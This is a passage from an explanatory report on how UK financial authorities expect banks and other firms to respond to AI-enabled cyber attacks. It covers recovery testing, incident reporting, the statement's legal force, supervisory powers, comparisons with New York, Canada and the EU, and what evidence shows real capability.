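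A bank can build up to running real payments from the third site or stand-in for a weekend. It might begin with a two-hour discussion for managers, then restore the payment service in an isolated network and time every step. The weekend test carries some risk of an outage, but it is the only one of the three that shows whether real payments would go through.

A good CBEST result is weak evidence that a bank could recover from an attack, because testers work on live systems and can't wipe the account database to see whether the bank could rebuild it. The Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

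Other exercises involve many firms or the authorities themselves:

| Exercise | Scenario | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CMORG's industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | October 2026 |
| The Bank's 2026 stress test (CORST26) | Disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties | Launched in April 2026, findings due in summer 2027 |
| The authorities' own exercise | Several frontier AI incidents at once | Planned for December 2026 |
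| The Bank's 2027 stress test | Disruption involving frontier AI | 2027 |

The Bank uses CORST, the new name for its cyber stress test, to explore how disruption could threaten financial stability and how well firms and the sector could recover. Systemic firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, so some will miss the frontier AI scenario, and smaller firms won't face it at all. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable as the 2026 one, its findings will come out in summer 2028, and that is too long for firms to wait.

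They can already use the 2024 findings, which the Bank published with a method for tracing how one firm's incident could grow into a financial crisis through financial, operational and confidence effects. Our second bank might use this method to ask which business customers would be unable to pay their suppliers by Wednesday, and what depositors would do if they saw a blank screen for 29 hours.

### Reporting an incident

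Firms must already report serious incidents to their supervisors promptly. The FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told about, and the PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 is similar. A firm that has lost personal data must also notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

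On 18 March 2026, the FCA, PRA and Bank published their final policy on reporting operational incidents and third-party arrangements. BCLP's *Cyber resilience in financial services* describes it as a single regime, in which firms report serious incidents through one portal and give structured information about the critical third parties they depend on. The rules take effect in March 2027 and bring stricter reporting timelines, according to CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response*.

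In the example, the second bank should contact its supervisors soon after 11 a.m. on Tuesday, when it realises it is under attack. It won't yet know how the intruder got in or how many servers are affected, and it should say so. If ten banks report the same kind of failure by noon, the authorities may be able to identify a shared supplier that none of them had suspected.

Faster attacks make it harder to write reports during an incident, because the people who know the facts are also trying to isolate the servers. The bank should assign the reporting to someone outside the technical team and prepare the form in advance. It should also keep the portal login and the supervisors' phone numbers outside its network, so that staff can still get them if an intruder encrypts it.

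## What legal force the statement has and how to judge a firm's response

A firm does not break a rule by ignoring the May statement, because the authorities set no deadline, metric or penalty in it. In a footnote to the text on the FCA's website, they write that it "brings together and reinforces existing messages". A board would still be unwise to ignore it, because the rules behind it are binding and the warning affects how supervisors will apply them. A firm that hides a serious incident from its supervisor, for example, breaks one of those rules.

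### Why a statement with no new expectations still matters

Many of the existing rules require an outcome rather than a particular measure, so firms may have to do more to meet them when the threat grows. The smaller bank in the previous section can restore payments within its 24-hour tolerance after an attack by a human intruder, but not after one by an AI agent. If supervisors now consider such an attack plausible, the bank no longer meets the rule on impact tolerances, even though the rule hasn't changed. DAC Beachcroft reads the statement similarly, as "recalibrating" firms' existing approaches to cyber risk.

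The statement also gives supervisors an obvious reason to ask what a firm did after 15 May. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the statement a "clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

The Tesco Bank case shows how much an earlier warning can count against a firm. In November 2016 criminals stole £2.26 million from its customers' accounts in about 48 hours. The FCA fined the bank £16.4 million almost two years later, and said the bank had received a very specific warning about this kind of attack but did not properly deal with it until the attack had started. The May statement is much more general, so it would be weaker evidence against a firm, but no bank can plausibly claim in 2027 that it had no reason to think about frontier AI.

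Suppose an intruder gets through the login page of the bank with the payment app in February 2027. If the bank can show that its board set a 48-hour limit in June 2026, paid for the staff to meet it and recorded the reason for each delay, it has a reasonable defence even though it lost money, because the rules require reasonable care, not perfection. If its only record is an email forwarding the statement to the IT department, it will struggle to explain what it did in the nine months after the statement.

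The May statement is one of several documents with the same kind of disclaimer. The FCA says the October 2025 practices on response and recovery contain no new guidance or additional requirements. It said much the same in April 2026 about its summary of the Cyber Coordination Group's discussions and, according to Regulation Tomorrow, said so again about its September review of how firms use frontier models. None of these documents adds a legal duty, but together they make it harder for a firm to argue that it could not have known what good practice looked like.

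### The rules that bind firms

| Rules | Main firms covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | Banks, building societies, most insurers, the largest investment firms, payment and e-money institutions, exchanges and FMIs | Stay within impact tolerances in a severe but plausible disruption |
| Outsourcing | Banks, insurers and investment firms, with separate rules for payment firms and FMIs | Supervise suppliers, remain responsible for their work and be able to leave them |
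| Senior managers regime | Banks, insurers and most other authorised firms, but not payment or e-money institutions | Each senior manager takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their own area |
| General principles of the FCA and PRA | Almost every regulated firm | Act with due skill and care, and manage risks adequately |
| Incident and third-party reporting, from 18 March 2027 | Almost every regulated firm, with lighter duties for many | Report serious incidents; many firms must also keep a register of third-party arrangements |

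The operational resilience rules matter most here, because the authorities refer to them when they tell firms to act. The PRA applies them to the banks and insurers it supervises, and the FCA applies them to a wider group that includes payment firms. The Bank has similar requirements for FMIs. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their impact tolerances. They must also keep a written self-assessment, which the board approves and supervisors can request at any time. Supervisors can therefore use their existing powers to check whether a firm has considered AI-driven attacks.

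The FCA's detailed operational resilience rules do not cover every firm the statement addresses. A small consumer lender that only the FCA supervises is a "regulated firm", so the authorities want it to plan for frontier AI. But it usually falls outside those rules and has no duty to set impact tolerances. The FCA would have to rely on its general principles, which make it harder to say exactly what the lender should have done.

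Under outsourcing rules, a bank remains responsible for work it gives to a supplier. The FCA fined the UK arm of the credit reference company Equifax £11.2 million in 2023 for failing to protect data it had outsourced to its American parent. Hackers had stolen data on about 13.8 million UK consumers from the parent's servers, and the UK company learned of this around five minutes before the parent announced it. Similar cases are likely. Araullo's *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge* reports that over 40% of the cyber incidents firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party.

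**The senior managers regime** makes individuals accountable as well as firms. To penalise a manager for a firm's breach, the regulator has to show that the manager was responsible for that part of the business and didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over his oversight of suppliers before the bank's failed IT migration. His case is relevant to managers who repeatedly accept the risk of an old server without new evidence.

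The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) describes proposals to cut significantly the number of roles that face enhanced regulatory checks. If they are adopted, it will be just as important to know who is responsible for patching the payment service.

Fines are the most visible result of a breach, but a supervisor usually has quicker options. The FCA or PRA can order a review by an outside specialist at the firm's expense, or stop the firm from taking on new customers until it fixes a problem. The PRA can also make a bank hold more capital. In serious cases, regulators can withdraw a firm's permission to operate or ban an individual from the industry.

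Given these powers, the absence of a penalty in the statement should not reassure anyone. The lack of a public case about frontier AI so far should not either, because enforcement is slow. The FCA and PRA, for example, fined TSB more than four years after the failure.

The FCA may be taking a tougher approach to firms' own use of AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect FCA supervision and enforcement over such failings at more than 200 firms. This suggests that the FCA is willing to apply its existing rules to AI without waiting for new ones, but it is not evidence that the FCA plans to punish slow patching.

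### The complaint that firms have to guess

The obvious criticism of the statement is that two firms can interpret it very differently. If two banks each take 30 days to fix serious flaws, one could cut that to 20 days and the other to two. Both would then fix flaws "more quickly", as the authorities ask, but only the second would have much chance against an attacker who needs three days to develop an exploit.

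Baker McKenzie, a law firm, also finds it unclear which firms the authorities meant when they suggested AI-enabled defences. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that the FCA reopened its "AI Input Zone" on 14 May, the day before the statement, to ask what "good" looks like in developing and using AI safely. That consultation was not about cyber defence, but its timing suggests that the FCA was still working out its own answer to a closely related question.

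In January 2026 the Treasury Committee had already criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury more broadly for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for stress tests based on AI, for practical FCA guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' accountability, and for the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

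The committee was writing before Mythos Preview and was mainly concerned with firms' use of AI. Its criticism is also less accurate now than it was in January, because the Treasury has designated nine critical third parties, including the three largest cloud providers, and the Bank has announced a stress test involving frontier AI. However, none of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the test will not start until 2027.

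The authorities and their defenders have three main replies to the demand for more precise instructions.

The first consideration is **proportionality**, because a single time limit for installing patches wouldn't suit every firm. A 12-hour limit might suit a bank with engineers on duty all night, but a payments firm with two engineers could meet it only by installing untested patches. A limit that both could meet would be too long for the bank.

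**Fast change** is a stronger argument. The financial industry's own targets changed between April and July, as the earlier comparison of FS-ISAC's advice showed. If the authorities had set a seven-day limit for patching in May, many firms would probably still have been working towards it in December, when the NCSC was advising IT teams to patch within hours.

The last reply is that **firms are responsible for their own risks** and know their systems better than a regulator can. A fixed rule can encourage people to meet it and stop thinking. Under the Cyber Essentials limit, for example, our bank could leave its medium-rated login flaw open for more than 14 days and still comply. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, made a similar point in November when he said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." But according to Financial News, he also said that firms had asked for clarity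 on what good cyber resilience looks like, which gives the critics some support.

These replies are persuasive against a single patching deadline for the whole sector, but less so against a common measurement. The authorities could ask every large firm to report how long it takes to fix serious flaws in the internet-facing parts of its important business services, without setting a target. Supervisors could then see which firms were falling behind, and a board could compare its bank with others. Firms might improve the figure by reclassifying flaws as less serious, so supervisors would have to check a sample.

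### The package of 19 November 2026

The November package is the authorities' most substantial answer to the request for clarity. Its two relevant parts differ in legal force.

The first is the draft guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber security, which the FCA lists as GC26/9. It proposes no new obligations. Firms can comment until 26 February 2027. Seers reports that it contains more detailed expectations on governance, incident response, recovery and supply chains. These fall within three of the five areas in the May statement, so a firm that has organised its work around those areas shouldn't have to start again.

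The second part is the set of effective practices on AI. These practices are non-binding, are not part of the regulators' formal expectations and are not open for formal consultation. The authorities published similar material on quantum computing.

The AI material has the weaker status, even though AI is what has changed the threat. This lets the authorities revise the practices whenever the models improve, without another three-month consultation, but it gives firms less protection for following them. The FCA's policy is not to take action against a firm for conduct in line with FCA guidance that was current at the time. Once the cyber guidance is final, a bank that follows it will have a much firmer defence than one that can only point to examples of good practice.

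The draft also has a narrower audience than the May statement. Shepherd reports that it mainly concerns firms that both the PRA and the FCA supervise, along with payment institutions, e-money institutions and investment exchanges. A consumer lender or small investment manager that only the FCA supervises is outside that main audience and can still borrow ideas from the draft, but some of it may not apply.

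Firms have good reason to respond to the consultation, and the most useful responses will be concrete, because a general request for "more clarity" will probably get a general answer. Our bank could describe the login flaw and ask whether the authorities would regard 48 hours as reasonable. It could also ask what evidence of recovery they would accept from a bank that can't safely switch off its live payment service for a test.

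A bank shouldn't wait for the final guidance. The rules that the guidance explains are already in force, and the authorities will need time after February to consider the consultation responses. The new reporting rules start on 18 March, less than three weeks after the consultation closes. A bank short of compliance staff should prepare for those first, because they are binding and have a start date.

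### How New York, Canada and the EU compare

Other financial authorities have said many of the same things about frontier AI, but some have been more specific.

**New York** has the most detailed binding rules. The last amendments to its cyber regulation for financial companies took effect in November 2025, so 2026 is the first full year in which all of them apply. Most covered companies must use multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses their systems, run a penetration test every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. By 15 April each year, the chief executive and the head of security must sign a statement that the company materially complied during the previous year, or admit that it did not. The smallest companies are exempt from some requirements, under published thresholds for staff, revenue and assets. But the regulation only requires companies to fix vulnerabilities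 in a "timely" way, according to risk, and it too sets no fixed number of days.

In April 2026, a month before the UK statement, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It suggests measures such as phishing-resistant authentication, cryptographic checks on internal messages and testing controls against AI-enabled attacks. The bulletin links these to numbered principles in existing guidelines, so a Canadian bank can see which expectation each group of measures supports, while a British bank has to work this out for itself.

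OSFI is also more direct about using AI for cyber defence, warning that institutions that don't "could face a widening capability gap". But it mostly presents its measures as things institutions "can consider", and like the UK authorities it sets no deadline.

**The EU** combines general advice with firmer supervision. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a joint statement by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities recommends automating scans and patches, segmenting networks and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Like their UK counterparts, the authorities say they are adding no requirements. But detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already require most firms to scan the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a week. The UK sets no comparable general frequency.

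The European Central Bank went furthest by requiring the largest banks to submit a "comprehensive action plan" by the end of October. In her letter to them, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, made faster patching, better monitoring and suppliers the top short-term priorities and said that replacing old technology could come later.

The ECB's approach is probably the most worth copying. Each bank proposes an action plan that fits its own systems, which deals with the problem of proportionality, and the supervisor can then check whether the bank carried it out. UK supervisors could ask for such plans under their existing powers. A British banking group with a large eurozone subsidiary may already have written one, and its UK supervisor could reasonably ask to see it. However, a plan only states what a bank intends to do, so supervisors will learn more from the results.

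### Why attention is not capability

The best recent figures on how UK firms have reacted come from the Bank and FCA survey mentioned in the section on boards. According to Financial News, 88% of respondents expected a moderate or high impact from frontier AI within two years, and 64% said patching and vulnerability management had gained the most management attention. The respondents may not be representative of the tens of thousands of firms the FCA regulates, most of which are small.

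The first figure suggests that the warning has led firms to take the threat seriously, but it does not measure whether they can deal with it. A bank could expect a high impact even if its defences were excellent, though a bank with terrible defences would have more reason to expect one.

The second figure measures the change in attention, not its level or its results. A bank whose executives used to ignore patching and now discuss it for ten minutes a month would report a larger rise than one whose executives have discussed it every week for years. Neither bank's answer would show how quickly it fixes serious flaws.

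There is also direct evidence that attention has not been enough. *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (Hodge, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that firms' existing controls can't keep up with the risks that AI creates or exploits. The FCA gave the warning in the autumn, months after the May statement, when many firms had presumably been discussing patching for some time.

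### What evidence to ask for

A better test is to ask for evidence that would look different if the firm lacked the capability. For example, a bank has to restore something to produce a timed recording of a successful restoration, but it can write an impressive recovery policy without being able to recover.

The table applies this test to the five areas and adds detection because the authorities ask for it without giving it a heading. The last two columns suggest what is proportionate for a large bank and for a payments firm with 25 staff, but these are not official requirements.

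| Area | Shows real capability | Shows only paperwork | Large bank | Small payments firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | A decision with a cost, such as delaying a product to replace an old server | Training slides and an attendance list | Directors see failed tests every quarter, and internal audit checks the figures | One named director reviews the main risks every quarter |
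| Vulnerabilities | Time from the announcement of a flaw to proof that every server has the fix | A patching policy, or the number of patches installed | Continuous tracking, with independent checks of closed flaws | Automatic updates wherever possible, and a short list of exceptions |
| Third parties | A timed search for one library, and a rehearsal without a major supplier | Completed questionnaires and certificates | Component lists it can search within an hour, and tested backups for critical suppliers | Emergency contacts for its main suppliers, and a workaround for the most important one |
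| Protection | A tester with a stolen staff password cannot reach customer data | A network diagram, or the invoice for a security tool | Regular attacks by specialist testers, and nightly checks between network zones | Hardware keys for administrators, and an outside test each year |
| Detection | Time to notice a staged attack that staff didn't expect | The number of alerts recorded | A team on duty day and night, with staged attacks every week | An outside monitoring company, which the firm tests every few months |
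| Response and recovery | A timed restoration, followed by successful payments | A recovery plan with the board's signature | A rebuild of the whole payment service in isolation each year | A full restoration to a new cloud account twice a year |

The October 2025 practices provide more useful examples for the last row, but most come from large firms, so a small firm should work out the purpose of each practice before copying it. For example, it may not need a third site if it can rebuild its whole service with a cloud provider in two hours. The FCA has made a similar allowance in its new reporting rules. According to its announcement, most firms that it alone supervises can report an incident on a short form.

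A supervisor or non-executive director can learn a lot in one afternoon by tracing how a bank handled a single serious flaw from the past month, chosen without warning the bank. The bank should be able to show when it heard about the flaw, which machines were affected, who decided what to do, when the fix went in and how staff checked it. If the records are scattered across several teams and nobody can say when the last server was made safe, the bank has a problem that its monthly report probably doesn't mention.

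Checking a small random sample of closed flaws is also worthwhile and takes little work. If the bank has wrongly marked 10% of them as fixed, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake. A clean sample doesn't prove that the records are perfect, but a supervisor who finds three mistakes in 20 has good reason to distrust the bank's other figures.

The trend since May matters as well as the current result. Suppose our bank took 11 days on average to fix serious flaws in its payment app in May and takes three days in December. It has acted on the warning, and its supervisor should give it credit. But it is still missing its own 48-hour limit, and the NCSC now talks about hours. The supervisor should ask what is causing the remaining delay and when the bank expects to remove it.

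Another useful question is which test last went badly and what the firm changed afterwards. A bank that has never failed a recovery exercise has probably been running easy ones. Supervisors need to respond carefully, because if they punish every failure that a firm reports honestly, firms will stop running difficult tests.

A firm's response should be proportionate to the harm it could cause, not only to its size. The EU authorities, for example, want firms to consider their complexity, risk exposure and connections with others as well as size. A payments firm with 25 staff may process wages for 60 other companies, whose employees could all go unpaid on the same Friday. That firm needs a faster and better-tested recovery than an investment manager with 200 staff whose clients can wait until Monday.
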